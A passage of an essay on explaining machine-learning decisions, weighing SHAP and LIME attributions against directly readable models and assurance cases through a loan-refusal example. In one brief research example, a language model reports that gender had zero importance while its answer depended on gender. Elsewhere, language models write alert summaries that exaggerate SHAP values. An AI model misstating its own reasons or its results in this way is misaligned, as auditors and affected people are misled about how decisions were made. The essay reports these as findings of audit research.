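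Lundberg and colleagues also argue against always choosing a simpler model. They simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model began to give weight to inputs unrelated to the outcome. They conclude that boosted trees (a model that adds up many small decision trees) can be preferable even when a linear model is equally accurate. The simulation is a fair warning against using a linear model to learn about health, but it doesn't make the linear model's own calculation any harder to follow, which is what Alice would care about.

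A bank that can compute SHAP values can also rerun its model on Alice's application with a larger balance and tell her the result. Still, an attribution is more informative than a bare refusal, so an organisation already committed to a complex model has a reasonable argument for producing one.

### Wolves in the snow

A classic experiment in favour of attributions comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

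Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that had mattered most to the prediction, and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

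| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a best case for attribution. The explanations were good evidence about the model because they would have looked quite different if the classifier had relied on the animals' faces. Most of the students drew the right conclusion from them.

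The experiment had a small sample, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and it lacked a comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so the results can't show whether explanations would have made them distrust a good one.

Ribeiro and colleagues did compare a better model with a worse one elsewhere in the paper. Both classified documents as being about Christianity or atheism. The worse model scored 94.0% on the usual test but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages, because it relied on clues such as message headers. The better one, trained after many such clues were removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People recruited online, who weren't experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better model when they compared explanations of the two, though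 the usual test scores would have led them to pick the worse one.

So attributions can help even non-experts judge a model. But the participants in both experiments, unlike Alice, were doing a developer's job, deciding whether a model was fit for use.

### Goodwill payments at BMW

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, studied SHAP at BMW. When a car develops a fault that its warranty doesn't cover, the dealer can ask BMW to pay part of the repair bill as goodwill. A rule-based system had settled about half of 688,879 such requests, and staff had to assess the rest. BMW had a boosted-tree model that could recommend what percentage to pay, but staff were reluctant to rely on it because they couldn't see how it reached its recommendations.

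The researchers first surveyed 36 people who worked on goodwill in one market: 16 assessors, 12 technical staff, and eight people, such as business specialists and managers, who checked the model against the company's aims. All the groups thought every proposed type of explanation would be useful, and attributions for single cases scored slightly higher than the rest. Haas and colleagues suspect many respondents hadn't fully understood the differences between the types.

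They then built a system around KernelSHAP and tested the explanations on the model. Small changes to a request, such as a slightly different mileage, changed the two highest-ranked inputs in at most 4% of cases, but changed the top five in about half. Replacing the highest-ranked inputs with random values markedly increased the model's errors, which suggests that those inputs affected its output.

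A second survey, of 23 people, asked about the explanations themselves. The most popular version was a written list of the main points for and against a payment. The median respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them work faster.

Haas and colleagues conclude that the explanations "significantly increase" the trust of all stakeholders. However, the statistical test they applied to these answers compared the groups of staff with one another, not trust with and without explanations. The survey also didn't measure whether the assessors worked faster or made better decisions. The researchers attribute the staff's new openness partly to greater transparency and partly to the staff's involvement in the design, and the study can't separate the two. They also warn that greater trust could lead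 staff to rely on the system too much. BMW funded the study and employed two of the researchers, though the researchers declare that the company had no say in the study's design.

The phrase "all stakeholders" is also too broad. The surveys covered BMW's experts and staff, but not the dealers who submit requests or the customers whose cars have broken down. Haas and colleagues thought, without asking them, that dealers and customers might like counterfactual explanations, which would show them how to get a larger payment.

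### Bank capital and money mules

Vadrevu's capital model estimates how much a portfolio spread across several stock markets could lose in a crisis. It uses Gaussian process regression, a flexible statistical method, to predict each market's average return and volatility, then turns these predictions into a single figure. Vadrevu ran three imaginary crises and checked whether the markets that fell furthest got the largest attributions.

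They roughly did. In a scenario of war in West Asia, the main driver of losses was the eurozone index, which fell by 40%, although Hong Kong's index fell further, by 45%. The make-up of the portfolio might explain this.

A bigger problem is that SHAP's inputs in this study are the regression's own predictions. The attributions explain how the final calculation combined those predictions, but not how the regression, which was the opaque part, produced them. The check also didn't involve any supervisors or auditors, so Vadrevu only infers that the charts would satisfy them.

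OCBC's system looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts are used to pass on the proceeds of fraud. A boosted-tree model scores customers using 280 inputs, TreeSHAP explains the scores, and a language model turns the ten largest contributions into a written summary for the bank's analysts. In a month of live use, the analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the old system of fixed rules.

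That is an impressive improvement, but it is the difference between two ways of detecting mules. To measure the value of the explanations, the bank would have had to give analysts the new alerts with and without explanations. The evidence on explanations is feedback from a team of three analysts, who found SHAP charts slow to read and preferred the written summaries. But when Zhang and colleagues had three language models write summaries for 20 alerts, the summaries sometimes exaggerated the SHAP values, occasionally tenfold.

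The bank learned from the attributions that age was the most influential input across 400 customers, and that the model tended to give older customers higher risk scores. Without the attributions, it might not have known how much age mattered. This is important because, as Zhang and colleagues recognise, inputs related to age could lead to discrimination and need regular review.

But reading SHAP values correctly is hard even for specialists. Zhang and colleagues report that low account activity pushes SHAP values down, and infer that inactivity is a stronger sign of a mule. By their own definition, a negative SHAP value lowers the predicted risk, so inactivity seems to make an account look less like a mule. This may just be a slip in the writing, but an analyst who relied on that sentence would look for the wrong accounts.

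### Who uses the explanations

The users in these studies are typical. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who weren't yet using explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Attributions were the most common type of explanation, and Shapley values the most common type of attribution.

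Engineers were the main audience. Of eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list in detail, five served engineers and three served other staff: loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people affected by the decisions. In all three uses for other staff, the organisations judged the explanations by completeness, which exact Shapley values always satisfy.

One firm in the study used Shapley values to explain credit models for financial institutions. Risk analysts reviewed the values before a model's launch to check whether it used the inputs a person would use. Loan officers could also see the values. The firm did not yet show them to borrowers but hoped to one day.

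The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. The explanations often disagreed with what experts believed, they could reflect accidental patterns in the data, and some types could leak private information. One researcher said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues note that it was sometimes treated as a formality.

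Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that helped to run the study, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most companies. *XAI in Practice*, the Partnership's summary of the findings, describes the techniques as "not yet up to the task" of improving transparency and accountability for outsiders.

More recent interviews suggest that the difficulty remains, at least in finance. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. One interviewee had shown SHAP plots to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team couldn't understand the plots, so the interviewee had to convert them into simple descriptions of how each input affected the score. Another said that explainability was "for the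 regulator mostly". Evite and colleagues didn't interview any customers, so their study doesn't show how well borrowers would understand the plots. But if a bank's own business staff need the plots explained, most borrowers probably do too.

### From the bank's staff to Alice

The bank might be able to translate the chart for Alice using the format of the credit firm in Bhatt and colleagues' study, in which customer support would tell people what percentage of the decision each input accounted for. The bars in Alice's chart have a total length of 0.35, and the bar for her account balance is 0.20 long, so the bank would tell her that her balance accounted for 57% of the decision and counted against her.

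An applicant whose bars were all half as long as Alice's would score 0.555, which is above the cut-off, and get the loan. The percentages would be the same, so the bank would give both applicants the same explanation, even though it refused Alice and accepted the other. The translation is easy to understand, but it leaves out the baseline, the score and the cut-off, which Alice needs to make sense of the refusal.

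A defender of attributions could reply that Alice doesn't have to read the chart herself. Shareholders benefit from audits of a company's accounts, even though few of them check the accounts themselves. Similarly, an expert could study the bank's attributions on behalf of its customers, and might well discover that the model relied on something it shouldn't, as the students discovered with the snow.

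This is probably the best way to extend the argument beyond the bank's staff. It requires an expert who is independent of the bank, has access to the model as well as the charts, and can report what they find. The risk analysts and assessors in these studies worked for the organisations whose models they were checking, or for their clients. Even a favourable report from an independent expert would be about the model in general. Alice would have better grounds for trusting the bank, but she still wouldn't know whether it had used the right figure for her balance.

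## The case for models that can be read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use models people can read directly where decisions can do serious harm, as in lending, medicine and criminal justice. On this view, the bank usually shouldn't have the complex model that arguments for attributions mostly take for granted.

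### An explanation that differs from the model

Her main argument runs as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and the bank could throw the original away.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore differ from it in some cases.
3. The reader can't tell which cases those are. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Alice has no way of knowing whether she is in the 10%.
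4. Since she can't rely on the explanation, it gives her no reason to rely on the model either.
5. A directly readable model avoids the problem, because its explanation is its own calculation.

This argument works better against LIME than against SHAP. LIME fits a second model, which got Ben's score slightly wrong. SHAP's bars add up to the right score for every applicant, not just 90% of them, but they leave a lot out. One of Ben's correct SHAP charts had a bar of zero for his income, though a high income would have tripled his score.

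The second step also doesn't follow, because a description can be incomplete without being false. "This model doesn't use gender" might be true of a huge neural network, even though it leaves out most of what the network does. So the argument shows that an explanation can't replace a complex model, but not that every statement in the explanation is unreliable.

Rudin's other arguments are harder to answer. An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's chance of another arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model summarised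 the predictions without describing how COMPAS calculates them, though COMPAS could still be unfair.

COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries. Alice's bank may have recorded her balance wrongly, and she could probably spot such an error on a five-line scorecard that listed the bank's entries next to her points.

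Alice would have to see the scorecard, though, because a secret one is as opaque to her as a neural network. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it.

### Models that show their own calculation

Lenders have used scorecards for decades. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, describe the usual recipe. The lender divides each input into ranges and calculates a "weight of evidence" for each range:

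ln[(g / G) / (b / B)]

Here g and b are the numbers of borrowers in the range who repaid and who defaulted, and G and B are the totals for all borrowers. Suppose 900 past borrowers repaid and 100 defaulted, and 90 of the repayers and 40 of the defaulters had less than $500 in the bank. The weight of evidence for a balance under $500 is ln(0.10 / 0.40), or −1.39, so a low balance counts heavily against an applicant. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then sets how much each input counts, and the lender converts the results into points.

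*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) points out that the conversion loses some accuracy. Rudin describes software that avoids this by searching directly for the best whole-number points. One of its scorecards predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five lines, including one point for two or more prior arrests and one point for release between the ages of 18 and 24. Anyone, including the prisoner, can add up the points and see that someone with just those two has a predicted risk of 73.1%, while someone with only one of them has a risk of 50.0%.

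An explainable boosting machine is more flexible. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes this type of model, which Microsoft Research developed, as a simple sum of contributions from the inputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The first term is a constant. Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how the score changes with one input. The model may also include terms for selected pairs of inputs. To explain Alice's score, the bank reads the height of each curve at her value for that input and adds up the heights, though in practice this takes a computer.

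The resulting bar chart could look just like a SHAP chart, but the bank can also show Alice the whole curve for account balance, where she can see what difference another $3,000 would have made. Unless balance also appears in a paired term, the answer is the same whatever her income or age. In a complex model, the effect of a larger balance may depend on everything else about her, so no single curve can give the answer. A SHAP bar describes only her actual balance.

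The height of each bar is still partly a convention. If the developer raised the whole balance curve by 0.1 and lowered the constant by 0.1, Alice's bar would change but every applicant's score would stay the same. The difference between two points on the curve would also stay the same, and she needs that difference to decide how much to save.

Because the calculation is open, researchers can use it to check other explanation methods. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained an explainable boosting machine on a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They applied KernelSHAP and LIME to the model as if it were opaque, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the model's own. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement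 and 0 means none, KernelSHAP reached 0.87 with 500 samples. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it had, and its top ten inputs included only about six of the model's top ten. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of importance.

The open calculation also helped with a fairness problem. With a single cut-off, the model found 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers could see that sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. By editing these terms and adjusting the constant for each sex, they cut the average gap from about 13 percentage points to one. Readability made this repair easier to inspect, but separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, even for an opaque boosted-tree model.

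### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models necessarily make more mistakes, at least on tables of meaningful data such as loan applications. Many developers expect more mistakes and would refuse to switch for that reason, even if they accepted the other arguments for readable models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as opaque ones, and an additive model she had helped build won a prize.

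She also offers a reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many models fit them about equally well, and a larger and more varied set of such models is more likely to include a readable one. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular bank will find a readable model that fits its data well.

Recent comparisons have produced mixed results, mostly reported as the area under the curve. For loans, this is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Kanziga and colleagues used Taiwanese data on defaults and, as a stand-in for lending decisions, East African data on who has a bank account.

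| Study | Prediction | Readable model | Opaque model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attack | 0.843 (explainable boosting machine) | 0.844 (pretrained model for tables) | 0.001 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | Account ownership, East Africa | 0.854 (logistic regression) | 0.873 (boosted trees) | 0.019 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | Default, Taiwan | 0.719 (logistic regression) | 0.775 (boosted trees) | 0.056 |
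| Alcarva | Default, southern Europe | 0.734 (logistic regression) | 0.792 (neural network) | 0.058 |

In a thousand pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, Alcarva's neural network would rank about 58 more pairs correctly than the logistic regression. That matters to a lender and to some applicants, since a more accurate model should refuse fewer people who would have repaid. But all three larger differences in the table involve logistic regression. An explainable boosting machine can fit curved relationships that logistic regression misses, so it might have narrowed the difference.

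How well a directly readable model performs also depends on the data. On the heart attack survey, even logistic regression scored 0.841. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive on tabular data but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

Rankings of models can make small differences look large. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model, including the explainable boosting machine, on 51 datasets. The best results generally came from combining many tuned versions of a model, and such combinations are hard to read directly. But the leaderboard rates models by how often they beat one another, not by how much, so a model that always won by 0.001 would be rated far above the others.

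Sometimes the choice of inputs matters much more than the choice of model. The heart attack survey also included questions about earlier diagnoses of heart disease and about chest scans, which may be consequences of a heart attack and so reveal whether one occurred. Removing these two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, fifty times the difference in the first row of the table. Rudin argues that readable models help developers notice such problems, and can therefore end up more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

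Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. That rule would still let a lender with Alcarva's results use the neural network. Her weaker proposal seems more useful here. It would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are, so the lender would have to show what it gains from a model its customers can't read.

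A readable model can also be unfair. Alcarva's logistic regression didn't use sensitive characteristics, yet the favourable-outcome rate for a disadvantaged ethnic and social group was 67% of the comparison group's. The neural network was worse, at 58%.

Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise, a logistic regression with a boosted-tree correction on top. It matched the boosted trees on the Taiwanese data, but some people's scores depended on the correction much more than others', which made those scores harder to read. In the East African data, this happened more often to people who might most need a readable decision. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a score in which the correction's share exceeded 30%, and people with no more than primary schooling were 32 points more likely than people with more schooling.

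### Whether readable models help their users

People may not follow how a model works even when it is simple enough to understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Some saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. Some saw how the model weighted its inputs and others saw only its predictions. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

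The two-input model was about as readable as a model can be:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those given a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then made their own estimate. People who saw this formula were clearly better at guessing the predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

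The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, which is much too high, because it counts every bathroom at full value. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, so seeing how the model worked made them worse at correcting its mistake.

A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, found the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment.

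The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for a task with little at stake. The experiments also compared visible weights with no explanation, so they don't show that a SHAP chart would have worked better.

The researchers had designed the strange apartment by reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. Reading the model therefore helped people looking for its faults but hindered those using it to price apartments. An auditor's job is like the researchers' task, while a loan officer's is closer to the participants'. Alice would want to predict what the model would do if her balance changed, which resembles the task the simple formula helped with most.

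### Where no readable model can do the task

Rudin wrote that she had yet to find a high-stakes task that required an opaque model. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that language models have changed this: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." For example, a scorecard can't process the text of Ben's application letter.

Developers can still make part of such a system readable. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, then adding up the similarities. They were roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A reader can see that the network matched the bird's throat to a particular sparrow's, but not why it rated the two as similar.

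Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network to reason from them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities, so a person who was refused a benefit could challenge a particular fact or link. The proposal is an untested design, and Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has found a reliable way to translate text into the network's variables.

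The bank could divide the work in a similar way. A language model could find Ben's income and debts in his letter, and a scorecard could turn them into a score. The language model might misread the letter, but Ben could check the two figures and recalculate the score.

That won't work if no readable model can make the judgement itself, as may be true of some medical scans. A hospital then can't use Rudin's argument to choose a model. But the argument is still a reason for the hospital to justify its model by testing how well it performs, since nobody can check the model's reasoning by following the calculation.

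## The case for treating attributions as evidence of narrower claims

People can make true statements about a model even if nobody can read it directly, and an attribution may help support some of them. On this middle view, a SHAP or LIME chart is evidence for a specific claim made to a specific audience, once somebody has checked that the claim follows from the chart.

*Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay in the newsletter *Burden of Proof*, compares explanation to compression because an explanation reduces a model's behaviour to something smaller and so always leaves something out. According to the essay, for a chart to count as evidence, organisations should establish and document what their method leaves out, when the remainder is reliable, what could make it unreliable, and how they know it is reliable now.

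*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. This formalizes one step in Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models, and it is a good reason not to claim that such an explanation describes the whole model.

### Two statements about Alice's score

Alice's bank could attach either of these statements to her chart:

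- The system is transparent.
- Account balance, income and age were the main inputs that lowered Alice's score, as measured by SHAP against the average applicant, with absent inputs drawn independently.

An auditor could check the second, longer statement by recomputing the chart, and might find it false. To refute "the system is transparent", the auditor would first have to find out what the bank meant by it. The limits of the longer statement are also fairly clear.

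*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) objects that SHAP and LIME don't commit an institution to any causal claim. A bank that sends only a chart can later choose whichever interpretation suits it. The paper proposes tying each attribution to a particular version of a causal diagram and signing the records cryptographically. Writing down the claim takes less work and would also help hold the bank to one interpretation.

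### Where a chart fits in an assurance case

Safety engineers typically connect claims to evidence with an assurance case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends this method for AI. The ICO's *Annexe 5* defines an assurance case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that gives confidence that a system has a particular property. The claim is that the system has the property, the evidence consists of records and test results, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

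Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". Their example is the US Army Air Force's effort in the Second World War to decide where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The higher figure didn't show that the fuselage needed armour, because the figures came only from planes that had survived, and planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

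A SHAP chart likewise supports a measured claim first. Suppose the bank wants to show that its model doesn't use applicants' postcodes:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Useful claim | The model does not use postcode. |
| Argument | If the model used postcode, SHAP would give it a noticeable attribution. |
| Measured claim | Postcode's average attribution across 1,000 applicants was near zero. |
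| Evidence | The SHAP results, with the data, settings and model version |

The argument is the weak part here, and a bank that simply presents the chart leaves it unstated.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of an assurance case for a network that does the same ventilator task as the two McDermid and colleagues compared. Jia and colleagues averaged DeepLIFT attributions over the whole dataset to support the claim that the network relied on clinically sensible factors. The top five inputs included the patient's sedation level, the oxygen supply and the ventilator's mode, which fitted the medical literature and clinicians' opinions. Other parts of the case dealt with accuracy, data quality and robustness, and some remained unfinished. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable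 in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

They were less careful with ethnicity, gender and age, inferring from near-zero scores that all three had little influence on the network's output. They don't report testing this by, say, changing a patient's gender and running the network again. They did generate examples of changes that would reverse one patient's prediction, but they kept age and gender fixed because a patient can't change them.

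Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for such arguments. An organisation has to show that its explanation method is suitable and faithful enough to the model, that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and that its format suits that audience. Their example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissue, and another makes a diagnosis from the map. Ward and Habli claim that this two-step logic is transparent to eye specialists, who work in a similar way. This is much easier to believe than the broader claim that either network is transparent, which they don't make.

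### Does the model use postcode?

Suppose an auditor has no idea whether the bank's model uses postcode, and so puts the probability that it doesn't at 50%. The bank then produces a SHAP chart in which postcode's average attribution is near zero. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 95% of models that ignore postcode would produce such a chart. For the other 5%, SHAP might assign postcode some credit because of sampling error or conditional draws. Suppose also that 60% of models that do use postcode would produce the same chart. Such a model might use postcode for only a few applicants, or postcode might raise some scores and lower others, so that the effects cancel out in the average.

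Out of 100 models that ignore postcode, 95 would produce a near-zero attribution, as would 60 out of 100 models that use it. A near-zero attribution therefore raises the auditor's belief that the model ignores postcode from 50% to 95/155, or about 61%.

The auditor could instead take real applications, change only the postcode, and run the model again. Suppose the scores stay the same for 95% of models that ignore postcode (the rest allows for testing mistakes) and for 5% of models that use it. If this model's scores stay the same, the auditor's belief that it ignores postcode rises to 95/(95 + 5), or 95%.

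| Result | If the model ignores postcode | If it uses postcode | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero attribution | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Same scores with other postcodes | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |

The direct test is stronger evidence because few models that use postcode would pass it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as one measure of evidence. In bad cases an attribution's ratio could fall to 1, meaning it provides no evidence, because for some models SHAP provably does no better than random guessing at questions like whether the model uses postcode.

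The direct test has to be thorough to justify the 5% figure. If postcode affects one applicant in a hundred, a test on ten random applicants would miss the effect about 90% of the time. A test on 300 would miss it about 5% of the time, provided the auditor tries enough postcodes for each applicant.

Bloomfield and Rushby also show that additional evidence helps most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. A second SHAP chart with the same settings would probably look like the first whether or not the model used postcode, so the auditor's confidence would stay at about 61%. The direct test alone would raise it to 95%, and combining the test with the chart would raise it only to about 97%, if the two methods' errors are independent.

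Even certainty about this claim wouldn't show that the bank treats neighbourhoods alike, because other inputs could stand in for postcode.

### Checks that qualify an attribution as evidence

Before relying on an attribution, the bank or an auditor should make five checks:

1. Measure the local fit, if the chart comes from LIME, and report it with the chart. TreeSHAP doesn't need this check.
2. Repeat the run. If the method uses random samples, new samples should give nearly the same bars.
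3. Record the baseline, along with the treatment of absent inputs and the versions of the model and software.
4. Test the model directly, by changing the input that the claim is about and running the model again.
5. Test the chart with its intended readers, by asking them what they conclude from it.

A good local fit can be misleading if it is measured on the wrong cases. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes a hypothetical medical model in which two biomarkers interact with the patient's age. If few of LIME's altered copies of the patient's record cover that interaction, the chart will show the biomarkers but miss the effect of age. The fit could still look good on those copies, so it would be wise to measure it on real patients similar to the one being explained.

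For a text model, the analyst should also record what counted as an input and how it was removed, since both choices can affect the result. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that deleting a word keeps the text natural. Replacing it with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, but the placeholder may not have appeared in the model's training data.

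Direct tests can check an attribution in two ways. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector that comes with a list of the pieces of input behind each decision. The researchers run the detector on those pieces alone, and then on everything else. If the list is right, the detector should make the same decision with only those pieces and a different decision without them.

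An auditor who tests only the inputs with long bars can miss others that affect the output. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example, using a language model's own account of its reasons rather than SHAP. The researchers told the model that Helen had done badly on the maths questions in a job interview and John had done well, then asked who was good at maths. The model answered John. It gave gender zero importance, but its answer depended on gender. An audit that chose factors in proportion to their reported importance would rarely have tested gender, so the paper recommends giving every factor some minimum chance of being tested. The same rule makes sense for SHAP and LIME charts, particularly when an input with a short bar matters legally or to the public.

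### What auditors' guidance asks for

In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues advise internal auditors to check whether their organisation has a policy on explanations, whether the explanations are accurate and suit the system's purpose, and whether the people using them have the training to understand them. They also advise auditors to look at logs of decisions, human interventions, and changes to the model or data. If a system has no explanations, auditors may treat that as a design flaw or produce explanations themselves.

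Damen and colleagues suggest basing the form of the audit on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. They also point to a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which doesn't prescribe any particular explanation method. They warn that LIME can give unstable results, and that having explanations isn't the same as meeting the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act. But they don't say how closely an explanation has to fit the model, or how much it may vary between runs.

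They insist that auditors consider an explanation together with the model's performance, and their own demonstration shows why. They trained a model on German loan data and used LIME to explain why it rated one application a bad risk. By their figures, 38 of the 59 applications that the model rated as bad risks were good ones, which the LIME chart doesn't show.

British guidance covers the argument around the evidence in more detail. The ICO suggests giving the person affected by a decision a summary of the assurance case, backed by a detailed version for experts and auditors. Alice could read a page in plain language while an auditor examined the test results. However, the wider guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

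The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* offers a template for claims about explainability in digital mental health services. Its criteria are whether each piece of evidence is relevant to its claim and sufficient to support it, and whether the case as a whole justifies the overall goal. It deliberately doesn't specify what evidence to use, partly because many of the necessary standards don't exist yet. The guidance therefore gives auditors no set threshold for accepting a SHAP chart as evidence.

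### Conditions that organisations rarely document

Critics of the middle view can accept its logic but object that organisations seldom do the checks. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* itself says the gap between LIME's simple model and the real one is "rarely quantified in practice". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanations produced after training can succeed in principle, but standard practice doesn't guarantee the conditions they need.

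Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, describes a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. Its team had SHAP and LIME, but nobody had been tracking the quality of the explanations. When auditors asked why the system had refused a particular transaction, the team couldn't give an explanation that met the required standard. By Pathak's measure, 23% of the system's decisions lacked an adequate explanation, as did 62% of its decisions on transactions above $10,000.

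This is one researcher's account of one system, and he uses it to introduce his own scoring method. The score combines how much of the prediction the top inputs account for, how closely SHAP and LIME agree, and how consistent the explanations are over time. It could catch some bad explanations, but it doesn't test the model directly, and SHAP and LIME can agree on a wrong answer.

A defender of the middle view can reply that missing checks count against a particular chart, not against the standard. Without those checks, the bank's chart supports only the claim that its software produced certain numbers. The checks also take little computing for a loan model. Trying 100 postcodes for each of 300 applicants takes 30,000 runs, and the bank needs to repeat them only when the model changes.

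This reply seems right but incomplete, because it lets the bank choose only claims that its charts can support. The Alan Turing Institute says its templates depend on consulting the people affected. That would help here, because applicants could tell the bank which claims they need it to prove.

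## Whether attributions describe the model faithfully

An attribution can support a claim about a model only if it faithfully describes what the model does. Showing that attributions add up to the model's output doesn't establish this, because correctly computed Shapley values always do. For example, Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, used TreeSHAP to explain a fraud detection model, and the attributions added up to the model's outputs to within two millionths.

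Whether the bars are right depends on what people take them to mean. Alice would probably take the −0.20 for her balance to mean that a larger balance would raise her score. An auditor might take a bar of zero to mean that the model ignores an input. Both can be wrong even if the software computes every SHAP value correctly.

### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Researchers don't have a list of the model's true reasons to compare an attribution with, so they test attributions indirectly. Most of these tests remove the inputs that the attribution ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. If those inputs matter to the model, the output should change a lot.

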